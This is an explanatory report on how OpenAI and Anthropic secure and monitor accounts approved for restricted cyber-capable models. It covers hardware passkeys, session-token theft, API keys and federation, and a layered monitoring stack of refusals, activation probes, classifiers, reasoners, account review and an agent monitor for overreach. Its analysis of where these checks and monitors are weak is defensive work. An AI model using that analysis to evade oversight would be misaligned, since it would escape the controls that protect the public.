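The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) grades sign-in methods in SP 800-63B, part of its *Digital Identity Guidelines*, which it revised for the fourth time in 2025. NIST wrote the guidelines for US government services, but companies widely use them as a benchmark. The guidelines define three authentication assurance levels (AALs). They use "factor" to mean something the user knows, something they have or a physical trait.

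| Level | What the sign-in needs | Does a synced passkey qualify? | Does a hardware security key qualify? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL1 | One factor, such as a password | Yes | Yes |
| AAL2 | Two factors, with a phishing-resistant method available as an option | Yes, if the syncing service meets NIST's conditions | Yes, with a PIN, fingerprint or password as the second factor |
| AAL3 | Two factors, phishing resistance and a private key that nobody can export | No | Yes, with a second factor and suitable hardware |

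A password with a texted code can still reach AAL2, although NIST restricts the use of text messages because of their known weaknesses. A service can therefore meet AAL2 and still use the kind of sign-in that the fake page defeated. To prevent that attack, the service has to require phishing resistance, not just offer it.

The rule against exporting private keys puts OpenAI's hardware requirement close to AAL3. But touching a security key proves only that someone has it, which is one factor, and AAL3 requires two. The device would also have to check a PIN or fingerprint, or the site would have to require a password. OpenAI disables passwords on these accounts, and its published criteria for security keys do not mention a PIN. A second factor matters mainly if someone steals the key, because a remote attacker can't touch it.

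### Evidence from real attacks

The best-known evidence comes from Google, which began issuing security keys to its staff in the early 2010s. *Security Keys* (Lang et al., 2016), a two-year study of the roll-out, found that about 3% of sign-ins with one-time codes failed and that none with security keys did. In July 2018, Google told the journalist Brian Krebs that none of its more than 85,000 employees had had a work account phished since it made the keys compulsory in early 2017.

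That record is impressive for a company that attackers target constantly. But it is Google's own account, has no comparison group, and covers a period when Google was also improving its other defences.

A 2019 study by researchers at Google and New York University offers a broader comparison. Doerfler and colleagues, in *Evaluating Login Challenges as a Defense Against Account Takeover*, examined more than 350,000 real attempts to hijack Google accounts. They measured how often an extra check at a suspicious sign-in stopped three kinds of attacker: automated programs trying stolen passwords, phishers sending fake pages in bulk, and people targeting a particular victim. Google published these rates alongside the study:

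| Extra check | Automated attacks stopped | Bulk phishing stopped | Targeted attacks stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texted code | 100% | 96% | 76% |
| Prompt on the user's phone | 100% | 99% | 90% |
| Security key | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The targeted attacks are the most relevant to approved cyber accounts, because a thief who wants restricted capabilities has reason to single out the few people with access to them. Codes sent by text message failed to stop about a quarter of those attacks.

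The perfect score for security keys should be read with some caution. It reflects Google's finding that no user who relied exclusively on security keys fell victim to targeted phishing during the investigation. Those users had chosen unusually strict protection and were probably more careful than most in other ways. The figures for codes and prompts are also old, and tools that relay a victim's code to the real site have since become much easier to obtain, so texted codes may well do worse today.

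In July 2022, at least 76 employees of the internet company Cloudflare received text messages with a link to a copy of its login page. Three typed in their passwords. The fake page was also built to collect one-time codes, but Cloudflare required security keys, so the attackers could not get in with the passwords alone. In a similar attack at about the same time, attackers got into the systems of the communications company Twilio.

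The two companies differed in many ways, so this was not a controlled experiment. But three Cloudflare employees were fooled, and the sign-in method still protected the company. The Google figures don't show whether the sign-in method or careful staff protected the accounts.

None of this evidence comes from AI accounts. The protocol works the same way whatever the account unlocks, so the protection against phishing should apply to AI accounts too. The value of the account may change how hard attackers try other methods, such as stealing a session after sign-in.

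### How OpenAI's requirement developed

On 30 April 2026, OpenAI launched a setting for people at high risk of attack, such as journalists and dissidents, and for anyone else who wanted the strongest protection. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Advanced Account Security* (2026), the setting replaces passwords with passkeys or security keys. It also disables account recovery by email or text message, so an attacker who takes over the user's inbox can't use it to reset the account. The setting shortens sign-in sessions, alerts the user to each login, and excludes the user's conversations from model training.

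The announcement made the setting compulsory from 1 June for individual members of Trusted Access for Cyber who used the most capable and permissive models. At that stage they could use software passkeys, so the rule removed passwords from these accounts but did not require a hardware key.

OpenAI announced during the summer that individual members would need a hardware-backed passkey from 1 September. Anyone without one would keep their ChatGPT account but return to ordinary model access. Yubico described that date as the start of the mandate, but OpenAI's help pages gave existing individual users until 1 October to comply.

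An individual applicant now has to set up the security features before starting the identity check. Enrolling in Advanced Account Security signs the account out of every device, which ends any intruder's session. The user then signs in again with one of the new methods and verifies their identity. This order makes sense because a verified identity is of little use if someone else already has access to the account.

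Even after approval, OpenAI can withdraw an individual's Daybreak access if they turn off Advanced Account Security or no longer have a qualifying hardware key on the account. To regain access, the user has to fix the problem, repeat the identity check and apply again, with no guarantee of approval.

### Different rules for organisations

Advanced Account Security is not available for accounts that a company manages centrally. Staff with these accounts usually use single sign-on, in which an employee signs in once to the employer's identity system, which then confirms their identity to other services. As an alternative, OpenAI in April allowed organisations with trusted access to attest that their single sign-on included phishing-resistant authentication.

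It is unclear whether that option still exists in the same form. OpenAI's current onboarding guide requires organisations to enforce single sign-on wherever they use Daybreak Red, but it does not mention the attestation or specify how employees must prove their identity to the employer's system. Single sign-on is only as strong as that identity check, so if the employer accepts a password and a texted code, an attacker can get past it with a fake copy of the employer's login page.

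By default, organisations that use GPT-6 Cyber through the API, which lets their own software call the model, must also give OpenAI a list of approved network addresses. This makes a stolen credential less useful to someone connecting from an address not on the list.

The published rules on devices are therefore stricter for individuals on the lower tier than for organisations on the higher one. An individual researcher with Daybreak Blue must own a certified security key, but a company with Daybreak Red may be able to let its staff sign in without one. OpenAI may impose further conditions during onboarding, and a well-run company can control its employees' devices in ways that OpenAI can't control an individual's. Still, an attacker would gain more from a Red account, so the case for requiring a key is at least as strong there.

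Members of a ChatGPT Business workspace who have individual Daybreak Blue approval must still meet the hardware requirement, but their workspace's configuration may prevent them from enrolling in Advanced Account Security. OpenAI directs people in that position to its support staff.

Anthropic asks for phishing-resistant sign-in but does not specify hardware keys, so a synced passkey can qualify. A synced passkey is cheaper and easier for customers and still protects against fake login pages, but it exposes accounts to an attacker who takes over the service that syncs it.

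### The costs of requiring hardware

The devices are fairly cheap for a working professional. The Next Web's *OpenAI now lets you lock your ChatGPT account with a hardware key* reported a price of $68 for OpenAI's pack of two YubiKeys, less than half the retail price. Users can also choose another brand. Advanced Account Security requires two sign-in methods, but only one has to be a qualifying security key, and the other can be a software passkey.

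A second security key is still a sensible purchase, because someone who loses their only one may be able to sign in with the other passkey but will no longer have the hardware that Daybreak requires. Yubico designed one of the two keys in OpenAI's pack to stay in a laptop's USB port. A thief who takes the laptop would also get that key, so it is safer to keep the spare somewhere else.

A user who loses every sign-in method can restore access with a recovery key, a single-use secret from a set saved during enrolment. According to OpenAI's *Advanced Account Security*, entering a recovery key starts a 48-hour wait before the user can complete the recovery. OpenAI's support staff cannot shorten the wait, reset a password or add a new sign-in method. A user who loses both the sign-in methods and the recovery keys may lose the account permanently.

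This strictness prevents attackers from gaining access by persuading support staff over the phone to restore an account. But recovery keys bring back part of the risk that hardware keys remove, because a user can type one into a fake page or store it where malware can read it. The 48-hour wait limits the damage by giving the owner time to notice and respond. The owner can also cancel the old keys by replacing the whole set. However, the wait can also keep an incident responder locked out for two days in the middle of an attack.

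Forrester's *OpenAI Makes Hardware Passkeys Mandatory For Its Highest-End Cyber Model* pointed out that organisations must also send keys to staff and replace lost ones, and that keys with only a USB-C connector don't fit every phone. Forrester also warned that people with limited dexterity or vision may find security keys harder to use. Someone who finds a phone's face recognition much easier can keep using it for other accounts, but it can't replace the security key for individual Daybreak access.

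Forrester noted that hardware passkeys may be unavailable in some places, so requiring them could exclude whole countries from the strongest models. Yubico has since extended the discounted pack to ten more countries, including Egypt, Malaysia and Mexico. Compatible devices from other makers may fill some of the remaining gaps, but researchers who have to import one will pay more and wait longer.

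Forrester suggested software passkeys as a more convenient alternative, with secure syncing through a password manager and continuous checks on the context of each session. That would remove most of the cost and make it easier to recover from a lost device, but it would also let private keys leave the device, which OpenAI's rule prevents. For most accounts, the convenience is probably worth the extra risk, since synced passkeys already stop ordinary phishing. The argument for hardware is stronger for the small number of accounts that can be used to produce working exploits on request, if OpenAI requires the device when those accounts sign in.

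## Which kinds of unauthorised access does a hardware key not stop?

A hardware security key proves that a registered device was present when someone signed in. It does not protect the session that follows, and it has no role when software calls a model with an API key, because nobody signs in. It also does not show what its holder intends to do.

### Stolen session tokens

Websites usually store a session token in a cookie, a small piece of data that the browser sends with every request. A copy of the token usually works from another computer. Helme (2026) pointed out in *We rolled out Device Bound Session Credentials to every Report URI login* that a sign-in method, however strong, ends in a string of characters that a thief can steal.

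Criminals collect these tokens with infostealers, malware that copies passwords, tokens and keys from an infected computer. Some cost a few hundred dollars a month to rent, according to IntelFusions' *AWS keys top the secrets infostealers steal, Wiz finds* (2026), which reported research by the cloud security firm Wiz. Wiz found infostealers disguised as game files, a sign that attackers target developers' personal computers, which often have less protection than office machines. A researcher who signs in to an approved account on a home computer could have that session stolen in the same way.

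Thieves sell the stolen data in bundles called logs. In September 2026, *Signing in without actually signing in*, by the sign-in software company Okta, examined a batch that a seller had released free on Telegram on 2 August, probably to attract paying subscribers. The batch held 7 GB of data in 5,871 folders, each from one infected machine. Okta searched the files for patterns typical of each provider's tokens, then counted the tokens that had not passed their expiry date when the batch appeared.

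| Provider | Unique tokens | Not expired | Infected machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 9,829 | 9,213 | 4,144 |
| Microsoft | 2,491 | 1,763 | 1,753 |
| Anthropic | 561 | 164 | 404 |
| Amazon | 349 | 254 | 245 |
| Cursor (a coding tool) | 32 | 16 | 26 |
| Poe (a chatbot service) | 28 | 25 | 26 |

The Google, Microsoft and Amazon tokens cover all of those companies' services, so many of the tokens' owners may never have used the AI products. Okta's conclusion that most of the infected machines held AI-related tokens is true only if Google's general tokens count as AI-related. Anthropic's tokens were on about 7% of the machines.

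OpenAI is missing from the table because its sign-in tokens use a different, encrypted format. Okta found 2,937 tokens in that format, mostly from OpenAI. A thief can't read an encrypted token but may still be able to use it. Okta counted 1,843 unexpired tokens across this format and a related unencrypted one, but gave no separate total for OpenAI.

Some of the unexpired tokens would not have worked, because a provider may cancel a session early and some employers accept connections only from approved network addresses. Okta also didn't report whether any of the accounts had access to restricted cyber capabilities. Its figures show that criminals regularly obtain AI sessions, but not how often they obtain sessions from approved accounts.

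The thieves may only want free computing, not cyber capabilities. Okta cited three recent thefts of AI access that cost the victims about $25,000, $600,000 and nearly $1 million. Such a thief could still come across an approved account and use it or sell it to someone who values it more. Criminals already have software that picks out AI accounts from large collections of logs.

### Shorter sessions and device-bound sessions

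The simplest countermeasure is to end sessions sooner. OpenAI's Advanced Account Security does this, although OpenAI did not state in its announcement how long a session lasts. Anthropic lets administrators set a maximum session length. According to its *Configuring session security settings*, the options are 1, 3 or 7 days in Claude Console, its platform for developers, and 7, 14 or 28 days on Enterprise plans. Without a limit, a session continues for as long as the user stays active, so a thief may be able to keep it alive by using it.

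Even one day gives an attacker a lot of time with a model like Astra, which took over a hardened operating system within 12 hours in OpenAI's trial.

Login alerts may miss this kind of theft, because they warn the owner when someone signs in, and a thief with a copied token doesn't need to sign in. OpenAI's *Managing active sessions in ChatGPT* describes a list where users can check the device, approximate location and sign-in time of each session, and log out of any they don't recognise. But a copied token may not appear as a separate session, because it belongs to one the owner started. People who sign in through an organisation's single sign-on can't use the list, so they depend on their employer to notice and end a stolen session.

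Device-bound session credentials are a stronger solution. TechSpot's *Chrome's new security feature could make stolen session cookies virtually useless* (2026) describes how Chrome implements them. When a session starts, Chrome creates a pair of keys and keeps the private one in a protected chip on the computer. The website stores the public key and issues a cookie that expires quickly. To renew the cookie, the browser must sign a fresh challenge with the private key. A thief who copies the cookie to another computer can use it only until it expires, because the private key can't leave the chip.

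A hardware key doesn't help if malware stays active on the victim's computer, because an attacker can work through that computer and its browser. Preventing or removing the infection is still necessary.

Google announced Device Bound Session Credentials in April 2024. Two years later, *Protecting Cookies with Device Bound Session Credentials* (Ackerman, Rubery and Ehinger, 2026) announced the technology's public release in Chrome for Windows. In August 2026, TechSpot reported that only some Chrome users had it, but by late September Helme described Windows support as complete and Mac support as still rolling out.

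Each website also has to add support, and few had done so. Report URI, the web security service that Helme founded, began offering device-bound sessions at every login on 1 September. It believed it was one of the first services outside Google to offer them. Three weeks later, 67.7% of its active sessions were bound to a device. Most of its users are developers and security professionals, much like the people who hold approved accounts. An AI provider with similar users could therefore protect about two-thirds of its browser sessions immediately, but it would have to decide whether to turn away everyone else.

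Report URI took just under four months to get device-bound sessions from first code to full roll-out, so the work is manageable for a small company. Neither OpenAI's announcement of Advanced Account Security nor Anthropic's rules for its Cyber Verification Program mentions device-bound sessions. Without them, malware could copy the token that keeps a user signed in to OpenAI, even if OpenAI required a hardware key at sign-in.

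Many approved users also work in desktop apps and command-line tools, where a browser feature can't protect them. A related method, Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP), requires an app to prove it holds a private key when it uses a token. *DBSC/DPOP as Complementary Technologies to FIDO Authentication* (Weeden and Ho, 2025), a white paper for the FIDO Alliance, presents both methods as additions to passkey sign-in.

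### API keys

A program that runs overnight can't wait for someone to touch a security key, so it usually identifies itself with an API key. Developers often save that key as plain text in a settings file, where malware can find it. Okta's batch of logs from 5,871 machines contained only 24 API keys that still worked, for Google Gemini, OpenAI, Groq and OpenRouter. But a buyer of the logs could have used any of those keys without a password or a second factor.

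IntelFusions reported that AI platforms accounted for about 5% of the stolen secrets in Wiz's larger collection, mostly OpenAI API keys, while credentials for Amazon's cloud made up 46%. Some of those cloud credentials may also give access to AI models, because companies can use both OpenAI's and Anthropic's models through Amazon.

Malware developers are also taking more interest in AI tools. In October, the security company Symantec warned that new versions of the Aoki infostealer could steal API keys and tokens from coding assistants, including Claude and Gemini (Coker, 2026, *New Aoki Infostealer Targets AI Coding Assistant Credentials*).

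Anthropic's *API Keys* shows that an API key may have an expiry date or never expire, and in one known case an intruder used a stolen key for about three weeks. Customers can set a spending cap, but this limits the bill more than the harm, since a working exploit may cost very little to produce. Restricting a key to approved network addresses, as OpenAI does by default for GPT-6 Cyber, is more effective.

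Replacing keys every week limits a thief to seven days of access, or three and a half on average if thefts happen at random points in a key's life. This makes old logs much less useful to buyers. It protects less against someone who uses the key on the day of the theft, or against malware that stays on the machine and copies the next key.

### Workload identity federation

A company can avoid long-lived keys by using workload identity federation. The AI provider then accepts proof of a program's or automated job's identity from a system the company already uses, such as its cloud provider.

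In the version that Anthropic's *Workload Identity Federation* describes, an administrator first chooses which identity system to trust. The administrator also creates a service account, which is a named identity for software with no email address or password, and writes a rule on which programs may use it. The exchange then works like this:

1. The identity system gives the program a signed token that states who issued it and which program it belongs to.
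2. The program sends the token to Anthropic and specifies which rule applies.
3. Anthropic checks the signature against the identity system's public key, then compares the details in the token with the rule.
4. If everything matches, Anthropic returns a short-lived access token for the service account.
5. The program includes the access token in its requests and repeats the exchange before it expires.

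Anthropic's *Use WIF with GitHub Actions* applies this to GitHub, where many companies store and test their code. GitHub can give each automated job a token that names the repository and the event that started the job. A company could write a rule that accepts jobs from the main branch of one repository and rejects jobs started by a pull request, which is a proposed change that may come from an outsider.

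Anthropic's access token lasts an hour by default, and an administrator can set any lifetime from one minute to 24 hours. The token also can't last more than twice the time remaining on the identity token, unless that would be under a minute. If the identity token has ten minutes left, the access token expires within 20 minutes, even if the rule allows an hour.

Federation reduces the damage from theft, but a stolen access token may still work until it expires. By default, the token gives the same access as an API key for that workspace, the part of the customer's account where the program runs. Anthropic cautions that federation is only as secure as the identity system behind it. Someone who takes over that system or the program can keep requesting new tokens, and a rule that is too broad may accept programs the company never meant to approve.

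A company switching to federation can also mistakenly leave an old API key in a program's settings, in which case Anthropic's software uses the key and ignores federation. The company may think it has stopped using long-lived keys while its programs still depend on one. Anthropic's *Secure access to the Claude Platform with Workload Identity Federation* (2026), which announced the general release in June, says API keys will continue to work alongside federation. It also says Anthropic records every exchange and request under the service account, so investigators can see which identity a program used.

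OpenAI's *Workload identity federation* describes a similar system for its API and, as a beta, for Codex. OpenAI rejects an API exchange if more than one rule matches, and it advises customers to match exact details instead of broad patterns. API customers can also choose a version in which the program must present an accepted certificate as well as the access token, so a thief who copies only the token can't use it.

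### Anthropic's account-security rules

Anthropic is making federation necessary in practice for software that uses its restricted cyber capabilities. The requirements depend on the access tier and become stricter for Defense Access on 15 December 2026.

| | Defense Access until 15 December | Defense Access from 15 December | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sign-in | Multi-factor | Phishing-resistant multi-factor | Phishing-resistant multi-factor | The same, plus single sign-on |
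| API keys in Claude Console | Must expire within seven days | Not allowed | Must be off | Must be off |
| Accounts and devices | No further requirement | No further requirement | Company-domain accounts, devices the organisation controls | The same, plus managed devices with malware protection |
| Outbound network controls | Not required | Not required | Required | Required |
| Background checks on staff | Not required | Not required | Required | Required |

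Anthropic's instructions on API keys for the two higher tiers are inconsistent. Applicants must attest that they replace keys at least every seven days, but the setup instructions for Claude Console require API keys to be turned off. In practice, Console customers have to turn them off, because Anthropic keeps a workspace inactive until it meets the requirements. Anthropic does not explain the seven-day wording, which may be left over from an earlier rule or may cover keys used elsewhere.

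The device and network rules address risks that a security key does not. If staff can use approved accounts only on computers the organisation controls, a game on someone's home laptop is less likely to expose a session. Outbound network controls restrict where those computers can send data, so they may stop malware from sending a stolen token to its operator.

Defense Access has no equivalent rules, even though it includes the Mythos models. Somewhat looser rules are reasonable for the independent researchers who can join this tier, because they have no company to manage their laptops. But the requirements are no stricter for large organisations, which could meet tougher ones. Customers who joined before the October changes also keep their old security requirements for the access they already had.

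### What an attestation is worth

Anthropic can enforce some of these rules through its own systems. It can see whether API keys are off and how many people have access, but it has no obvious way to see an employee's laptop, the company's firewall or the result of a background check. For those controls, it relies on the organisation's attestation, a formal statement that they are in place.

An attestation has some value because it makes the applicant read the requirements and perhaps fix a weakness before signing. It also gives Anthropic grounds to act if the statement turns out to be false. For a managed service, the firm has to confirm six security commitments. A company officer must sign off, which makes it harder to blame a junior employee later.

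Honest mistakes may be a bigger problem than lies. A manager may believe that everyone uses a company laptop when two testers use their own. Without an audit, Anthropic may learn about those laptops only after a theft.

Some applicants provide independent evidence. An in-house red team can submit a current ISO/IEC 27001 certificate or a SOC 2 Type II report, in which an outside auditor examines how a company's controls worked over a period. But it can instead submit the cybersecurity section of its annual report, or show that it has run a paid bug bounty programme for at least a year. A testing firm's CVE credit provides no evidence about the security of its own laptops or firewall.

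An attestation alone is therefore weak evidence that a control works. Anthropic could strengthen it by auditing a random sample of approved organisations, or by asking for reports from their device-management software. Small firms would find this expensive, so it would make sense to start with the two higher tiers, where a stolen account is most dangerous.

### Weak account recovery

An attacker who can't get past a security key may try to persuade someone to replace it. OpenAI has blocked the obvious ways of doing this for individuals, but in an organisation that uses single sign-on, the employer's help desk may still be able to register a new device for an employee who has lost the old one. If the help desk's identity check is weak enough to pass with a convincing phone call, an attacker could get into the account without the original key.

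The employer can require a spare key, confirm a request through a contact method already on file, have a manager approve it, or impose a waiting period, as OpenAI does for individuals.

### Borrowed keys and malicious users

A hardware key is hard to copy, but its owner can easily lend it to someone else. A PIN doesn't prevent this, because the owner can share that too. A fingerprint reader makes lending less convenient, but the owner can still sign in and hand over the laptop. In each case, the provider sees a valid sign-in.

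People may share access with good intentions, for instance so that a colleague can finish an urgent test. The best remedy is to make it easy for that colleague to get separate access. Anthropic lets administrators add people without a new application, up to the tier's limit. An organisation that exceeds its limit loses access in every workspace until it removes the extra users. This enforces the limit on named accounts, but a team that has run out of places may be tempted to share an account.

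An approved firm's customers are a different risk, because they may have purposes the firm doesn't know about. Anthropic considers who the work is ultimately for and is more cautious about applicants that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers. It also considers whether someone could compel an applicant to hand over its access. A security key can't prevent that, since an employee acting under a government order would sign in normally.

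A hardware key also does not stop a malicious user who signs in with their own account. White (2026) points out in *Authentication does not equal authorization* that a passkey confirms who logged in but not what they intended. A provider could ask for another touch of the key before especially sensitive work. This would make a stolen session less useful, but a malicious account holder would still have the key and could touch it again.

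Strong sign-in can help investigators connect activity to a person, which may discourage some insiders. The possibility of session theft weakens that connection, because a guilty user can claim that malware copied the token. Device-bound sessions would make this excuse less believable by showing that the requests came through the user's computer, although malware could still have been controlling it.

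## How do providers monitor what approved accounts do?

After sign-in, a provider can judge an account only by its activity, whether the user is the approved researcher or a thief with a copied session token. OpenAI has described its monitoring system in some detail. Anthropic's public pages cover the rules for approved users more fully than the technology that enforces them.

### One request through OpenAI's checks

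Suppose a tester with Daybreak Blue asks GPT-6 Sol for a proof of concept for React2Shell, the web-server flaw from 2025, to run on a test copy of an employer's server. Five checks may apply.

| Check | What it examines | When it acts | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's trained refusals | The conversation | As the model answers | Refuses some legitimate work |
| Activation classifiers | Numbers inside the model as it works | During the answer | Can interrupt an answer partway through |
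| Topic classifier | Prompts and answers | Quickly, on every conversation | Sends harmless security work for a second look |
| Safety reasoner | Conversations that a classifier has flagged | After a flag, more slowly | Needs a second model to assess the first one's answer |
| Account review | Behaviour over time | Often after the user has the answer | Takes staff time in some cases, and a mistake affects the whole account |

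OpenAI does not say how many seconds of delay these checks add or how much they cost to run, so the timing and cost entries are inferred from the checks' design.

OpenAI's first safeguard is to train its models to refuse requests that its policies prohibit, even when a user disguises them. In OpenAI's test with a fixed set of cyber jailbreaks and no other safeguards running, GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59% of the attacks, GPT-6 Sol 79.8% and Astra 91.5%. The comparison favors the newer models because OpenAI had designed the attacks to beat earlier ones. On a separate set of real chats, which OpenAI scored for safety from 0 to 1, GPT-5.6 Sol did slightly better than its successors, averaging 0.983 against 0.970 for Astra and 0.957 for GPT-6 Sol.

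The React2Shell request is not a jailbreak, and GPT-5.6 Sol usually helped with proof-of-concept requests once Blue removed the outer filters. So on an ordinary account, those filters are the main thing stopping such requests.

### Activation classifiers

A language model turns text into long lists of numbers, called activations, and uses them to work out its next word. An activation classifier is a small program that detects patterns in those numbers that tend to come before harmful output. The simplest kind, a linear probe, raises a flag when:

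w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + wₙaₙ > t

Each a is one activation, and each w is a weight the probe learned from examples of harmful and harmless conversations. The developer chooses the threshold, t. A lower threshold catches more misuse but interrupts more legitimate work. OpenAI does not specify in its description whether its classifiers are this simple.

A probe adds little computation because it reads activations the model already produces. It may also be harder to evade than a filter that checks only the wording, because the model has to represent what a disguised request means before it can answer.

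If the pattern suggests harmful content is coming, OpenAI's system stops sending text to the user and runs a separate check. If the check confirms the harm, the system blocks the rest of the answer. Otherwise the text continues, and the user may notice only a short pause. Stopping first is sensible with exploit code because a provider can't take back text the user has already received.

OpenAI has to train and adjust these classifiers separately for each model, because activation patterns differ between models. It introduced them with GPT-5.6 Sol and the cheaper GPT-5.6 Terra, but not with GPT-5.6 Luna, the fastest and cheapest of the three. It pauses answers in this way only for higher-risk uses. GPT-6 Luna has the same safeguards as GPT-5.6 Luna, so a Blue user who switches from GPT-6 Sol to GPT-6 Luna is subject to somewhat different checks.

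### The topic classifier and the safety reasoner

Every conversation also goes through a two-stage system, whether or not anything has paused the answer.

The topic classifier only determines whether the content relates to cybersecurity or to biology and chemistry, the areas where OpenAI applies these safeguards. A request for a React2Shell exploit clearly relates to cybersecurity. For Astra and GPT-6 Sol, OpenAI runs more than one topic classifier, some of them based on activations, and a flag from any of them sends the conversation to the second stage.

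It makes sense to set the first stage to flag generously. The second stage can correct a false alarm, but it never receives a conversation that the first stage has missed. The recall of the whole system, meaning the share of real misuse that it flags, is the product of two shares:

overall recall = share of misuse that stage one flags × share of that flagged misuse that stage two recognises

If each share were 90%, the system would catch only 81% of misuse.

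The second stage is a model that OpenAI calls a safety reasoner. It resembles gpt-oss-safeguard, an open-weight model that OpenAI released for classifying content against a written policy. The reasoner determines which category in OpenAI's list of threats an answer falls into, if any, and blocks the answer if that category is high-risk. Because it reasons before it decides, it is slower and more expensive to run than the topic classifier, so using it on every conversation about unrelated topics, such as cooking, would waste a lot of computing.

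On an ordinary account, this system blocks some help that the model itself has not refused, such as large-scale automated vulnerability research or code that chains several exploits together. OpenAI can give trusted-access members a more permissive configuration, which lets the system identify the React2Shell request as exploit development and still allow the answer.

OpenAI also monitors whether Astra is exceeding its users' instructions. This monitor runs whenever Astra uses tools, which the company says takes significant computing power. It works alongside Astra without holding up each step, so a harmful action can happen before it intervenes. If it detects a serious problem, it can pause or end the conversation. In ChatGPT and Codex, the user may be able to review what happened and resume, but a task running through the API stops. Companies can also have alerts sent to their own security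 teams, who know better than OpenAI which systems the tester was supposed to be working on.

This monitor could particularly inconvenience penetration testers, because it checks for signs such as unauthorised access to sensitive data, and an authorised test can look much the same. Before Astra's release, OpenAI warned that its extra safety checks might slow or stop legitimate defensive work. They might also interrupt agents on long tasks with no obvious connection to security.

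### What approval changes

Sources differ on how much of this system remains in Daybreak Blue. Axios described Blue as access to GPT-5.6 Sol "without its system-level cyber guardrails". eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Launches GPT-5.6-Cyber for Advanced Defensive Security Testing* said the same but added that the model could still refuse some highly dual-use requests. OpenAI referred more vaguely to "safeguards tailored to authorized defensive security work".

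OpenAI explained in the Astra card that trusted-access programmes do not remove monitoring or permit the highest-risk kinds of help. They also keep some blocks and enforcement for each field.

Blue probably switches off the automatic blocks on dual-use work but leaves the classifiers running and the most dangerous requests blocked, which would make these descriptions compatible. OpenAI does not list the blocks that remain. It tested a Blue configuration of Astra that relaxed the blocks on dual-use work, but began offering Astra through Daybreak with its full production cyber safeguards.

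Losing the blocks matters even if the monitoring behind them is unchanged, because without a block, the user already has the exploit code by the time a flag gives the provider a reason to investigate. If the React2Shell tester is really a thief, monitoring may end their access after one exploit or after twenty, but it may well not prevent the first. For dual-use requests from approved accounts, how quickly the provider follows up on a flag is therefore about as important as how accurate the classifier is.

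### Reviewing the account

When an account reaches a set level of risk in OpenAI's monitoring systems, it may get a deeper automated review and, in some cases, a human review. These reviews combine many signals about the account's behaviour and can detect patterns across conversations that no single message would reveal.

OpenAI prohibits malicious activity. It may also act against dual-use activity if it sees signs of malicious intent or a pattern of escalation towards harm. Its examples for cybersecurity are vulnerability research at scale and repeated attempts to chain exploits. An approved researcher may have good reasons to do either, so a reviewer also needs to know what the researcher has permission to test.

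Depending on the product and the circumstances, OpenAI may:

- monitor the account more closely;
- move it to a configuration that blocks more requests;
- prompt the user to apply for a trusted-access programme;
- remove access to the most advanced cyber or biology capabilities;
- suspend or ban the account.

When an ordinary customer keeps running into blocks, it is useful for the provider to invite them to apply, since they may be a defender who didn't know the programme existed. An invitation has little value for someone who is already approved, so the provider's main choices in that case are to monitor the account more closely, tighten its limits or remove its access.

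OpenAI has also trained Astra with a second, stricter refusal boundary, which the company can switch on for accounts it considers higher-risk. The model then refuses most of the dual-use requests it would normally allow. OpenAI also gives its monitors more context for high-risk users, which helps them detect misuse that develops gradually.

This gives OpenAI an option between doing nothing and closing the account. If a researcher's activity suddenly changes, the company can limit any damage while it finds out whether the researcher has a new project or someone has stolen the session. A mistake also does less harm, because the researcher can still use the model for other work. But OpenAI does not explain how the stricter boundary combines with trusted access. An approved researcher whom the system wrongly rates as high-risk might get less help than an ordinary customer.

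The thresholds for these steps vary between products, and OpenAI expects to keep changing them. It has not published them, which is understandable because a misuser could stay just below a published threshold. But without them, an honest user can't tell which activity led to a restriction or how to avoid another.

#### Judging the request or the person

OpenAI has changed the balance between these two approaches. Its *Cyber Safety*, written for GPT-5.3-Codex in early 2026, described account-level safety checks. A user whose account triggered them could lose access to the model and had to join Trusted Access for Cyber to get it back. The company planned to switch to checks on individual requests in most cases and hoped that very few people would need to join the programme.

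When the system makes a mistake, checking individual requests is fairer than restricting whole accounts, because the user loses one answer rather than access to the model. Request-level checks are also easier to evade, since each request may look harmless by itself. By September, OpenAI was blocking particular answers as they appeared and reserving account-level action for repeated or more worrying behaviour. The company called account-level enforcement a "coarse tool" and acknowledged that it could affect valuable defensive work.

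The problem is worse when many people use a model through one API account. A security company might have fifty analysts working through software that sends every request under the company's name. If one of them attacks a former client, OpenAI may be able to trace the attack only to the company's account, and restricting that account would interrupt the other forty-nine analysts' work.

OpenAI's partial solution is a safety identifier, a label that a customer can attach to each request to show which end user it came from. OpenAI can then act against that user alone. The identifier is of little help if the customer gives every user the same label or lets a banned user return under another.

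### Anthropic's automated flags and human reviewers

Anthropic also combines automated classifiers with review of approved users. According to *Section 3*, an online summary of the cyber chapter in the Claude Mythos Preview system card, Anthropic monitored that model with probe classifiers, which detect patterns in a model's activations. Anthropic sorted activity into three categories, one of which was prohibited use. It has since released several Mythos models and may have changed the design.

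Members of the Cyber Verification Program get what Anthropic calls "reduced blocking classifiers". By default, humans review automated safety flags, so an employee may read an approved account's flagged work. Anthropic therefore requires data retention, with some exceptions. Amazon Bedrock does not yet support human review, so Anthropic offers the programme there only to customers who have such an exception.

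A human reviewer can consider things that a classifier may miss, such as whether a company that applied to test its own website has any reason to study the control software of a power station. But people are slow compared with a model that can write an exploit in minutes. Anthropic's programme page does not specify how quickly reviewers respond to flags or whether they review all of them.

#### The notice to approved applicants

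Anthropic tells applicants about the monitoring when it approves them. *You have been approved into the Cyber Verification Program!* (2026), an email that one successful applicant received on 2 September, said that Anthropic would no longer, by default, block dual-use work such as basic penetration testing, red teaming and bug bounty work. Anthropic would still block prohibited activity, including ransomware, bulk data theft, and command-and-control infrastructure (the servers an attacker uses to direct infected machines).

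The looser safeguards covered only the uses the applicant had described and were subject to "ongoing monitoring". Anthropic could narrow or revoke them if the account's activity fell outside those uses. It kept a similar power when it reorganised the programme in October.

An applicant's description therefore helps Anthropic decide whether to approve the account, and later gives reviewers something to compare the activity with. If a bug hunter who described testing web applications starts working on industrial equipment, the change is suspicious even if each request would be normal for another approved user. A vague description such as "security research" is much less useful because almost anything fits it. Anthropic could easily strengthen its monitoring by asking applicants for precise descriptions and making it simple to update them when the work changes.

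The notice may also discourage misuse. An employee who knows that someone at Anthropic could read a flagged conversation has a reason not to use the company's account for an attack of their own. But a thief who has stolen a session never receives the email and has less to lose if Anthropic closes the account.

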